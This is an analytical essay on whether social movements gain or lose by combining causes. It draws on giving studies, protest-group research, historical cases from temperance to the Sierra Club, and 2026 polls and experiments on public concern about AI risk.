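In 2021 Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx used American tax data to study giving after deadly tornadoes. In areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, households gave over $1 million more for each person it killed. Charities based in those areas did not lose money. The estimates rule out a loss of more than about $16 for every extra $100 given. Tornadoes strike largely at random, so something else is unlikely to have caused the rise in donations.

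Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found that major disaster appeals increased total giving among British donors with accounts that hold money for charity until the donor decides where to send it. The appeals affected when these donors gave to other charities, but did not reduce how much they gave to them overall. This was true even though such donors might be especially likely to take from one cause to give to another, because they have already set the money aside.

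Both studies count against the idea that helping one cause reduces people's willingness to help others. They are also better evidence than most of the spillover experiments, because they track real donations over a longer period than a survey covers. If AI safety groups resemble other charities in this respect, a listener who donates to pandemic research is unlikely to give them much less as a result.

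That comparison has some weaknesses. People give after a tornado out of sympathy for those who have already suffered, while a warning about AI is meant to get them to prevent something. Weber thinks worry fades after a single action, but sympathy may not. The studies also covered causes as different as disaster relief and local museums, which donors probably never thought of as one problem. A listener who has just heard that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are parts of a single emergency may be more willing to let one donation count for all three.

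## Movements that merged or split their causes

An organisation that takes on a second cause has to commit its name, staff and members to both, and some staff or members may object, whereas a donor can give to each cause separately. Sociologists and historians have followed such organisations for decades, much longer than any experiment on messages lasts. But the organisations weren't assigned their causes at random, so it is harder to tell how the second cause affected them.

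### Gamson's 53 groups

Research on the subject starts with the sociologist William Gamson, who studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 to see which had succeeded. Many of the groups in his book, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), were trade unions. A group could win acceptance, meaning its opponents recognised it as speaking for legitimate interests, or new advantages, meaning some of what it wanted for its members. An employer who recognises a union but refuses to raise wages has granted only acceptance. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, 58 percent of the groups won at least one of the two. *What Works?* (Fuller 2005) reports that 49 percent won most or all of the advantages they sought.

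Giugni (1994) notes in *The outcomes of social movements*, a review of the field, that Gamson found single-issue groups succeeded more often than groups with several issues. This seems to favour keeping causes apart, but the difference may be due to the groups' aims rather than the number of issues. Gamson also found that groups that wanted to replace their opponents, such as revolutionaries, rarely succeeded, and revolutionaries usually have several grievances.

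Suppose 20 groups have a single issue, and two of them want to replace their opponents. Another 20 groups have several issues, and 12 of them want to replace their opponents. If 10 percent of the groups that want to replace their opponents succeed, and 70 percent of the rest do, the success rate is 64 percent for single-issue groups and 34 percent for multi-issue groups. Single-issue groups look almost twice as successful, although the number of issues had no effect on any group's success.

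A single issue can also be a large one. Porter Magee (2019), in *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing*, reports that among groups that did not try to replace anyone, 68 percent of those with bold goals won acceptance, compared with 56 percent of those with limited goals. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, even if the percentages covered all 53 groups, but they give no reason to think that a group does better by asking for little.

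Other researchers soon reanalysed Gamson's published data. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, examined many characteristics at once. By Giugni's account, the best predictor of success was not trying to replace an opponent, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, and specific and limited goals. This result is more useful than the simple comparison of single-issue and multi-issue groups because it separates the breadth of a group's coalition from the breadth of its demands.

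A second cause could harm a movement by creating factions. In Gamson's sample, 43 percent of the groups formally split, and these groups succeeded less often. Fuller suggests that factions compete for the same resources and spend their time fighting one another. Academics surveyed for Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) chose infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the internal problems that most threaten a movement. But people also quarrel because they are losing, so failure may have caused some of the splits.

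The most serious challenge came from Jack Goldstone, who found in 1980 that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded. In his analysis, success depended on the timing of national crises, such as wars and depressions. If he is right, a campaign's choice between one cause and several matters less than whether the campaign still exists when a crisis creates an opportunity.

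### Survival and recruitment

Taking on many issues seems to make it harder for a group to survive. *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations* (Olzak and Johnson, 2018) followed environmental groups over time and found that those working on several unrelated issues were significantly more likely to disband than specialised ones. It argues that specialised groups convey their purpose more clearly.

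A group can also disband because it has won, as when a campaign saves the forest it was formed to protect. Such closures don't explain the result, since they should make specialised groups close more often, not less. A likelier problem is that some groups may have added issues because they were already short of money and hoped to attract new donors. Their lack of money, rather than their breadth, would then have led them to close.

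*The pitfalls of winning* (2010) compares two American organisations that campaigned for women's right to vote, using their periodicals from 1910 to 1930. It concludes that focusing on a single issue helps an organisation respond faster to events but makes it harder to keep members mobilised over the long term. After the vote was won in 1920, members who had joined only for that cause had no further reason to attend meetings.

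Combining causes seems to help movements recruit people. *Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) examines the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. Some of the movement's organisations were "hybrids", which combined opposition to war with another cause or identity, such as feminist or veterans' groups against the war. People who had been active in other movements were more likely to join hybrids than people who hadn't. Hybrids were also more central in the network of contacts between organisations and brought more people to demonstrations.

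That is good evidence that a hybrid can reach people whom a pure peace group would miss. But Heaney and Rojas surveyed people at demonstrations, so their sample would have left out anyone who stayed at home because the organisers kept bringing up other causes.

People who join a movement through another cause may leave the movement because of that cause. In a 2011 article based on 5,398 surveys of antiwar protesters, Heaney and Rojas found that Democrats withdrew from the protests after their party won the elections of 2006 and 2008, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

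The U.S. antiwar movement had two large coalitions that disagreed about how many causes to take on. ANSWER denounced American imperialism in general, while United for Peace and Justice kept its demands narrower to attract more allies, and at one protest was less given to what Inside Higher Ed called "tackling all injustice on the planet." The coalitions split in 2005. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) found that their protests drew people with different political attitudes but a similar mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics. The wider set of demands therefore didn't attract a noticeably wider public.

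A movement can also be broad while each organisation in it stays narrow. Levitsky's *Niche Activism* (2007) describes organisations that specialise in one task, such as lawsuits, lobbying or protest, and rely on others in the movement for the rest. A campaigner who worries that a narrow group will neglect related problems could support a second group instead of widening the first.

### How selection can mislead

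Famous movements are a poor sample of movements in general. *Movement Emergence and Success* criticises sociologists for relying on case studies of major movements, which leave out the places where people had a grievance but no movement appeared. The project it describes started instead with 20 communities that had reason to mobilise, and only one produced a movement.

Even a random sample can mislead if the list it comes from is incomplete. Suppose 100 narrow groups and 100 broad ones form, and 20 of each succeed. Historians know of all the successes. They also know of 60 of the 80 broad groups that failed, because those groups left newspapers and manifestos. Of the 80 narrow groups that failed, only 20 left a trace. In the historical record, 20 of 40 narrow groups succeeded (50 percent) but only 20 of 80 broad ones (25 percent), even though the true rate was 20 percent for both.

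The five cases below have this problem too, since something dramatic happened in each, which is why people still argue about them. They can show how a second cause brought in members or drove them away, but not how often either happens.

### The Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union began in 1874 as a campaign against alcohol. Frances Willard, its president from 1879 until her death in 1898, broadened its aims under the slogan "Do Everything", which let local branches work on votes for women, prison reform, kindergartens, labour conditions or peace. In *Woman and Temperance* (1981), the historian Ruth Bordin counts 39 departments in 1896, of which 25 dealt wholly or mostly with matters other than alcohol.

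Willard thought the problems were connected, because drunken husbands beat their wives and spent their wages, and women could not vote against the saloons. She later came to believe that poverty led people to drink, as well as the reverse. In an 1893 address she told members that the policy had grown out of the work itself, and that "the temperance reform should be in everything". The message and the demands were broad, but the coalition was less so, because most members were Protestant women. The policy also had limits. In the 1890s the journalist Ida B. Wells publicly attacked Willard for excusing white Southerners' attitudes to lynching.

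The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned for many causes and still had about 150,000 members by the early 1890s, more than ten times as many as the main organisation for women's suffrage. A woman who would never have gone to a suffrage meeting could join to protect her home from drink and come to support the vote later. The union also won changes in the law. By the early 1900s, every state required schools to teach children about the dangers of alcohol, and many states had raised the age of consent.

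Frances Willard's "Do Everything" policy also hurt the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. After Willard allied the union with the small Prohibition Party, the Iowa lawyer J. Ellen Foster, a Republican, led a group of members out in 1889 and set up a non-partisan rival. In the same years the union took on heavy debts for an office tower in Chicago, so the policy doesn't explain all of its later financial trouble.

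The Anti-Saloon League, which Howard Hyde Russell founded in Ohio in 1893, campaigned for laws against the sale of alcohol and took no position on anything else. K. Austin Kerr's history *Organized for Prohibition* (1985) describes how the league raised money through regular pledges, largely from Protestant churchgoers, and hired full-time staff. The league backed any candidate who would vote "dry", including drinkers such as Warren Harding, a senator and later president who voted for Prohibition.

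The Anti-Saloon League's message and demand were narrow, but its coalition was broad. Suffragists, factory owners, progressive reformers and members of the Ku Klux Klan could all support a ban on saloons, and the league never asked them to agree about anything else. It began campaigning for a constitutional amendment in 1913. Congress approved one in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

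The Anti-Saloon League's focus on alcohol alone seems to have helped bring about Prohibition, because legislators knew the league could swing a close election and would not punish them for their other votes. People often cite this as proof that single-issue campaigns win, but other factors also helped. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 had allowed a federal income tax, which made the government much less dependent on alcohol taxes. The war with Germany then turned many Americans against brewers, who were often of German descent. Many voters in 1917 had also sat through the temperance lessons that the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had got into schools, so this broader organisation may have built the public support that the league mobilised.

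The Anti-Saloon League's success in winning Prohibition left it without a purpose. Its leaders argued over whether to focus on enforcing the law or educating the public, donations fell, and in 1933 the country repealed Prohibition. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which also worked on other causes, still exists.

### The American Equal Rights Association

In May 1866, a year after the end of the American Civil War, abolitionists and campaigners for women's rights founded the American Equal Rights Association to demand the vote for all adults, whatever their race or sex. At the founding convention, Frances Ellen Watkins Harper, a Black poet and lecturer, made the moral argument for joining the causes: "We are all bound up together in one great bundle of humanity." Joining them was more than a strategy for Harper, because a Black woman could not obtain her rights from a movement that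 addressed only race or only sex.

Others opposed bundling because they thought politicians had room for only one reform. In 1865, the abolitionist Wendell Phillips called for "one question at a time" and said that this was the hour of the Black man. He could act on this view because he influenced how abolitionists spent their money. In *Fighting Chance* (2011), the historian Faye Dudden argues that his refusal to release funds for women's suffrage did much to sour relations between the two sides.

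The first test was in Kansas, where men voted on two separate suffrage measures in November 1867. The measure for Black men received 10,483 votes (about 35 percent), and the one for women received 9,070 (about 31 percent). Each side blamed the other's cause for the defeat. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony, who had campaigned for women's suffrage there, accepted help from George Francis Train, a rich Democrat who made openly racist speeches. Train then paid for their newspaper.

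The association broke apart in May 1869 over the Fifteenth Amendment, which would forbid states to deny the vote because of race but not because of sex. Stanton and Anthony opposed it, and Stanton argued that educated white women deserved the vote before Black and immigrant men. Frederick Douglass, the leading Black abolitionist and a longtime supporter of women's suffrage, replied that the vote was a matter of life and death for Black people, whom mobs were dragging from their houses and hanging from lamp-posts. Harper now sided with Douglass, saying that if the nation "could only handle one question", Black women should not stand in the men's way.

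Harper still believed the causes belonged together, but she had changed her mind about what Congress would do, or was at least willing to accept less for the time being. People can share the same moral reasons for bundling causes and still disagree about when to do it.

Stanton and Anthony formed the National Woman Suffrage Association that month. In November, Lucy Stone, Henry Blackwell and others who supported the amendment formed the rival American Woman Suffrage Association. The National association dropped its alliance with the campaign for Black men's suffrage but made broader demands for women, taking up issues such as divorce and equal pay. The American association concentrated on the vote and kept a broader coalition through its ties with abolitionists.

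The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870 but did not ratify an amendment for women's suffrage until 1920. Republicans in Congress expected Black men in the South to vote for them and did not expect the same of women, so they would probably have treated the two demands differently even if the association had not split. The dates therefore don't show that dropping women's suffrage saved the Fifteenth Amendment, or that the split delayed votes for women by half a century.

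The later history doesn't suggest that unity was decisive either. The two women's suffrage organisations merged in 1890. Colorado, Utah and Idaho gave women the vote over the next six years, but no other state did until 1910. In *Feminism and Suffrage* (1978), Ellen Carol DuBois sees the break with abolitionists as the start of an independent women's movement that no longer had to wait for their support. The women who led it gained from this, but many Black women were left without an organisation that put both Black rights and women's rights first.

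### Martin Luther King and the Vietnam War

On 4 April 1967, at Riverside Church in New York, Martin Luther King called on the United States to stop bombing Vietnam and set a date for withdrawing its troops. He had criticised the war before, but never so fully or to such a large audience.

In his speech against the Vietnam War, King made the causal argument that the war was taking money and attention from programmes against poverty, so anyone who wanted those programmes to succeed had to oppose it. His other arguments were moral. He pointed out that the army was sending young Black men to defend liberties abroad that they did not have at home. He had also been telling angry young men in American cities not to use violence, and they had asked him about Vietnam. He said he could not go on condemning their violence while keeping silent about his government's. On this moral view, the speech was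 right even if it hurt the civil rights movement, so evidence about its consequences can't show that he was wrong to give it.

Within a week the board of the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation, called any attempt to merge the civil rights and peace movements "a serious tactical mistake" that would help neither. The New York Times made a similar complaint in an editorial headed "Dr. King's Error". King answered that he had never proposed a merger and challenged the NAACP to say whether the war was right or wrong. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because King had broadened his message and demands but was not asking anyone to combine organisations, budgets or memberships.

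Martin Luther King's speech against the Vietnam War in April 1967 got a great deal of attention, most of it hostile. President Johnson, who had signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, wanted nothing more to do with him. In a Harris poll that spring, 73 percent of Americans disagreed with King's position on the war. The peace movement gained its most famous speaker, and on 15 April King led a march of at least 100,000 people in New York.

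Whether the speech lost King public goodwill is less clear, because much of it had already gone. In a Gallup poll eight months earlier, in August 1966, 63 percent of Americans viewed him unfavourably. By then King had taken the movement north to Chicago, where it demanded that white neighbourhoods open their housing to Black families, and riots in several cities had frightened white voters. Donations to King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, had also begun to fall before the speech, as David Garrow's biography *Bearing the Cross* (1986) recounts.

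The legislative record doesn't show much damage either. A bill against discrimination in housing died in the Senate in September 1966, before the Riverside speech. The Senate passed a new one in March 1968, eleven months after the speech. The House passed it on 10 April, six days after King's murder, so it is impossible to say how the bill would have fared there otherwise.

The NAACP may even have benefited from keeping its distance. Fuller describes a "radical flank effect", in which a more radical group makes a moderate one look more acceptable to officials and donors. In the early 1960s, when younger groups began holding sit-ins, donations to the NAACP rose about tenfold over several years. No one has shown that something similar happened in 1967, but if it did, King's decision to take on a second cause could have hurt his own organisation without hurting the civil rights movement as a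 whole.

### ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in March 1987. Anyone who came to its Monday meetings could speak and vote. It dealt with a single disease, but it demanded faster drug trials, cheaper medicines, clean needles, housing, care for prisoners and, eventually, health insurance for everyone.

ACT UP's Treatment and Data committee taught itself virology and clinical trial design. Its members at first shouted at officials from outside their buildings and later sat on the officials' committees. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how this expertise won them influence but also separated them from the rest of ACT UP. By 1991 some women in ACT UP, angry about how government researchers were treating women with HIV, proposed a moratorium on meetings with those officials. The proposal was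 intolerable to people who were dying and thought the next meeting might speed up a drug. In January 1992 a group from the committee left and founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

Both sides had moral reasons. Members who wanted a broad agenda said that a new drug was of little use to a homeless woman without a doctor, and that a movement that cured only people with good insurance would have failed. Those who left said that without a working drug everyone would die, insured or not. The two sides made different predictions about what would save the most lives, and they also cared about different people.

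The Treatment Action Group (TAG) had a narrow message and demand, and few coalition partners. It chose its own members and had only a few dozen. In July 1992 Mark Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves presented TAG's detailed critique of AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. A June 1993 law adopted one of the group's main ideas by giving the agency's Office of AIDS Research control over the AIDS budget.

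In late 1995 and early 1996 the US government approved the first protease inhibitors, which keep HIV from making working copies of itself. Combined with older drugs, they made AIDS treatable, and American deaths from it fell by almost half in 1997. The Treatment Action Group (TAG) helped shape the trials, but its split from ACT UP should not be credited with the treatment, because drug companies had been developing these compounds since the 1980s. TAG also did not always push for speed, and in 1994 it angered other activists by asking for a larger trial of the first of these drugs before approval.

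ACT UP's wider agenda also had successes. After years of pressure from women in the group, the government expanded its definition of AIDS in January 1993 to include cervical cancer and other conditions, which allowed more women to qualify for benefits. In 1990, members working on homelessness had founded Housing Works, which still provides housing and care. In *Let the Record Show* (2021), a history based on interviews with 188 former members, Sarah Schulman argues that these campaigns are central to the movement's history and that accounts of a few heroic treatment activists leave out most of the movement.

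ACT UP shrank after 1992, having lost some of its most expert members to the Treatment Action Group. But many members had also died, others were exhausted, and some expected more from the government after Bill Clinton's election that November. ACT UP's San Francisco chapter had already split in 1990, also with treatment activists on one side. The same division in two cities suggests that it came from combining causes, not just from personal quarrels in New York.

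The work of TAG and Housing Works looks much like the niche activism that Levitsky describes, since each took one part of a broad agenda and worked on it full time. But unlike a new specialised group, they benefited from ACT UP's mass protests, which had already led officials to take AIDS activists seriously.

### Climate activism since 2019

The climate movement had a broad coalition well before 2019. *Seeking Visibility in a Big Tent* (Thorson, Edgerly and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers of the People's Climate March in September 2014 deliberately included as many kinds of groups as possible. The march, reportedly the largest climate mobilisation up to then, brought together labour unions, churches and scientists, and the organisers did not ask them to agree on a particular policy.

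Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg started in Sweden in 2018, began with a simple demand that governments listen to the scientists and keep to the Paris climate agreement. The strikes of September 2019 drew more than six million people worldwide by the organisers' count. The message broadened that November, when Thunberg, Luisa Neubauer of the German branch and Angela Valenzuela of the Chilean one wrote in an essay that "colonial, racist, and patriarchal systems of oppression" had created the climate crisis and that all of them had to go. In the United States, the Green New Deal resolution of February 2019 had already broadened the demands by combining emissions cuts with guaranteed jobs and health care.

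Supporters had moral reasons for widening the agenda. People in poor countries have done least to cause climate change and will suffer most from it, so many activists regard a campaign that ignores injustice as incomplete. A wider agenda might also bring in people who would not march for environmental reasons alone. The experiments on packaged policies give that idea some support, but the packages included infrastructure and unemployment payments, not a position on a war.

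#### The dispute over Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza, Thunberg posted a photograph of herself with a sign reading "Stand with Gaza". A few days later, activists used Fridays for Future's international Instagram account to accuse Israel of genocide and Western media of brainwashing their audiences. The German branch, one of the largest, said the post did not represent its views. Neubauer said she was disappointed that Thunberg had said nothing specific about the Jewish victims of 7 October. Fridays for Future had no central body that could settle its position, so a few people with access to a shared account could publish one in the whole movement's name.

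At a large climate march in Amsterdam in November 2023, a man took the microphone from Greta Thunberg and said he had come for a climate demonstration, not a political view. Thunberg and other Swedish activists answered such complaints in the Guardian that December. They wrote that the movement had always been political because it had always been a movement for justice, which included speaking up for people under bombardment in Gaza. German activists felt that their country's history gave them a moral duty to speak against antisemitism, so each side would have had to give up a principle to keep the coalition together.

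The German branch's own estimates of attendance show how much of its decline came before the dispute.

| Nationwide strike in Germany | Participants, by organisers' estimates |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.4 million |
| September 2021 | 620,000 |
| September 2022 | 280,000 |
| September 2023 | 250,000 |
| September 2024 | 75,000 |

Attendance had dropped by 82 percent before October 2023, so Gaza can't have caused most of the loss. The pandemic contributed more to the decline. Haßler and colleagues (2021) studied 46,881 German-language tweets with the movement's hashtag and found that activity was already falling before the first lockdown and fell sharply during it.

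The 70 percent drop the following year was steeper than any before it, and the quarrel may have contributed. But other events also drew on the same people. In January 2024 hundreds of thousands of Germans demonstrated against the far right. Fridays for Future helped organise some of the rallies, so some of its members were still protesting. These demonstrations drew far more people than climate protests did that year.

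Thunberg later sailed with boats carrying aid to Gaza in June and September 2025, and Israeli forces detained her both times. The voyages got worldwide coverage, little of it about the climate. This is probably the clearest loss of attention in this case, though a famous activist can change subjects without a movement deciding to bundle its causes.

#### The Sierra Club

The naturalist John Muir and others founded the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, in 1892. Donations surged during Donald Trump's first term, and the club's leaders used the money to take up racial justice and the rights of workers, gay people and immigrants. In July 2020 its executive director, Michael Brune, wrote that the club had to reckon with racist remarks by Muir and with its own history of excluding people. He and others argued that pollution does the most harm in poor and Black neighbourhoods,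 and that the club had neglected the people who lived there. The club broadened its message and demands in the hope of attracting a broader membership.

In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it had counted in 2019. It had laid off staff three times since 2022 and faced a projected $40 million deficit. Its board had dismissed Ben Jealous, Brune's successor, in August 2025. The newspaper blamed the new causes for much of this and described volunteers and staff who felt the club had lost sight of the environment. The club's leaders stood by the decision to widen its work.

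A loss of that size is hard to dismiss, and the members' complaints are direct evidence that the second set of causes drove some people away. But the club widened its agenda when its support was at a peak. Many of its new supporters had signed up out of alarm at Trump, and some would have left after he lost the 2020 election whatever the club did. The count of four million also included people who had only signed a petition. The club also faced accusations that it had mishandled sexual misconduct, and disputes between its managers and its staff union. It had also hired people on the assumption that the donations would continue.

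Other climate organisations ran short of money at the same time. In November 2025 Politico reported that 350.org, which had led campaigns against oil pipelines, was suspending its work in the United States after its income fell. Because 350.org also had a broad agenda, its troubles could reflect that breadth or simply a bad year for climate groups. A better test would compare the Sierra Club with conservation groups that received the same surge of donations after 2016 but worked only on land and wildlife. If those groups also lost half of their new supporters, the Sierra Club's social causes would explain only a small part of its decline.

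Climate legislation did not rise and fall with the movement's membership. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, when the strikes were already much smaller than in 2019 and the Sierra Club was beginning its layoffs. The act combined climate measures with lower drug prices and new corporate taxes, and it passed the Senate by one vote. In July 2025 a Republican-controlled Congress repealed or cut back many of its climate measures. Both results depended much more on which party held the Senate than on how many causes climate activists had taken up.

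## What polls and message experiments show about AI among other worries

The climate movement had millions of supporters before it took up other causes. Campaigners on AI risk are in a different position, because most people say AI concerns them when pollsters ask about it, but hardly anyone names it unprompted as one of their country's main problems.

### Unprompted answers

The polling company Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. It doesn't offer a list, and people can give more than one answer. The table shows the percentage who gave each of several answers in each month from January to July 2026.

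| Answer | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Cost of living or inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer, diseases or viruses | <0.5 | <0.5 | 0 | 0 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |
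| Advancement of computers or technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |

Gallup has no category for AI. The closest is the one in the last row, which included fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed in July.

Climate change and pandemics, which speakers often bundle with AI, ranked almost as low. War ranked higher, but most of those responses concerned a war already under way, and Gallup doesn't count nuclear war separately. So a speaker who adds pandemics to a talk on AI is not linking AI to a problem already on most Americans' minds.

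Unprompted answers can change fast. The share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5 percent in February to 8 percent in April, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. But the share naming technology was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall, so these figures can't show whether the war drew attention away from AI.

The question probably misses some concern about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may just say "jobs", and people asked about problems facing the country today are unlikely to name a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Still, AI also ranks low in surveys that ask about it alongside other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below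 war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, and far more chose nuclear war than AI.

AI was not a leading issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026 either. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped voters' priorities in late October (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In another survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

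In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) predicted that AI or data centers would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93 percent predicted that the cost of living would be. The staffers were guessing about voters, but they help decide how members of Congress spend their time.

Even that 6 percent overstates interest in AI risk, because it includes data centers. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72 percent of people opposed having an AI data center in their community. An election fought over data centers could draw more attention to AI without getting anyone to think about losing control of it.

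### Concern when a pollster raises the subject

The results look very different when the question mentions AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

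That same month, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

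People can be very worried about AI without ranking it first. The same is true of climate change. In spring 2026, 44 percent of Americans worried about it "a great deal", close to the record of 46 percent (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). But no more than 1 percent named the environment in any month when Gallup asked its open question.

The prompted figures suggest that many people would be receptive to a warning about AI, but the unprompted ones suggest that a politician who ignores AI will lose few votes over it. The prompted figures may also exaggerate support for regulation, because respondents can agree that companies should slow down without having to say what else the government should put off in order to regulate AI.

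In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both aims, but disagreed more about whether the government should prioritise limiting AI's environmental harm. A campaign for human control might therefore keep its appeal to both parties if it added jobs to its message, but lose some of that appeal if it added the environment. Nobody has tested this, and people may react differently to a combined message than to separate questions.

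### Changes since 2025

AI's low rank seems to have changed little since 2025, although some kinds of worry have grown. In Gallup's open question, technology was no more prominent in July 2026 than in January. In the World Economic Forum's survey of experts, adverse outcomes of AI rose only one place between the 2025 and 2026 editions in both the two-year and ten-year rankings.

The share of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Worry about losing control of AI may have grown too, but the polls asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Trippenbach and colleagues put this worry at around 60 percent in the polls they reviewed in 2025, compared with Quinnipiac's 73 percent for a threat to human survival.

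Gallup's July poll also came before September, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Unprompted mentions of AI may have risen since the July poll, but the midterm polls suggest they did not rise enough to rival mentions of the cost of living.

### The distraction hypothesis

People who work on AI debate a similar trade-off within their field. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction from AI draws concern away from the harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made versions of this argument, and so has Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta.

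Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
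- it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from dealing with present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment has risen sharply. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT's success explains the growth more simply than talk of extinction does, and they add that the extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, so the paper isn't neutral. Their objection is still fair, because the critics they discuss offer little evidence that warnings about extinction caused the boom.

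That version of the hypothesis is about money, laws and who gets heard. Another version, which is much easier to test, is about public opinion. It is the claim that someone who has just read about extinction will take biased algorithms less seriously.

### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether such narratives distract the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

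Participants in each experiment, except for a control group, saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and a third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

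| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

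The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made people think it more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Participants in all groups still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and about as significant if they occurred. (This is weaker support for the claim that people care more about present harms than it may seem, since harms that have already happened are bound to look more likely.)

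The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. People who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias would matter less, perhaps because those harms seem minor compared with extinction. Adjusting for multiple tests is reasonable here, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. After the adjustment, the p-value (the probability of seeing a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051. That is just above the threshold, and it gives little reason to conclude that the headlines had no effect.

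In June the same rating rose slightly. Judging by their unadjusted p-values, the two estimates seem about equally precise. If so, their average is roughly −0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.2. That is compatible with either no effect or a fall of about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

The May and June estimates also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May sample was British, and May participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while June participants rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap.

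These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss AI's present harms. They are weaker evidence about worry and attention, which the ratings didn't measure. People also gave their ratings in the same survey in which they saw the headlines, so the results don't show the effect of months of such coverage.

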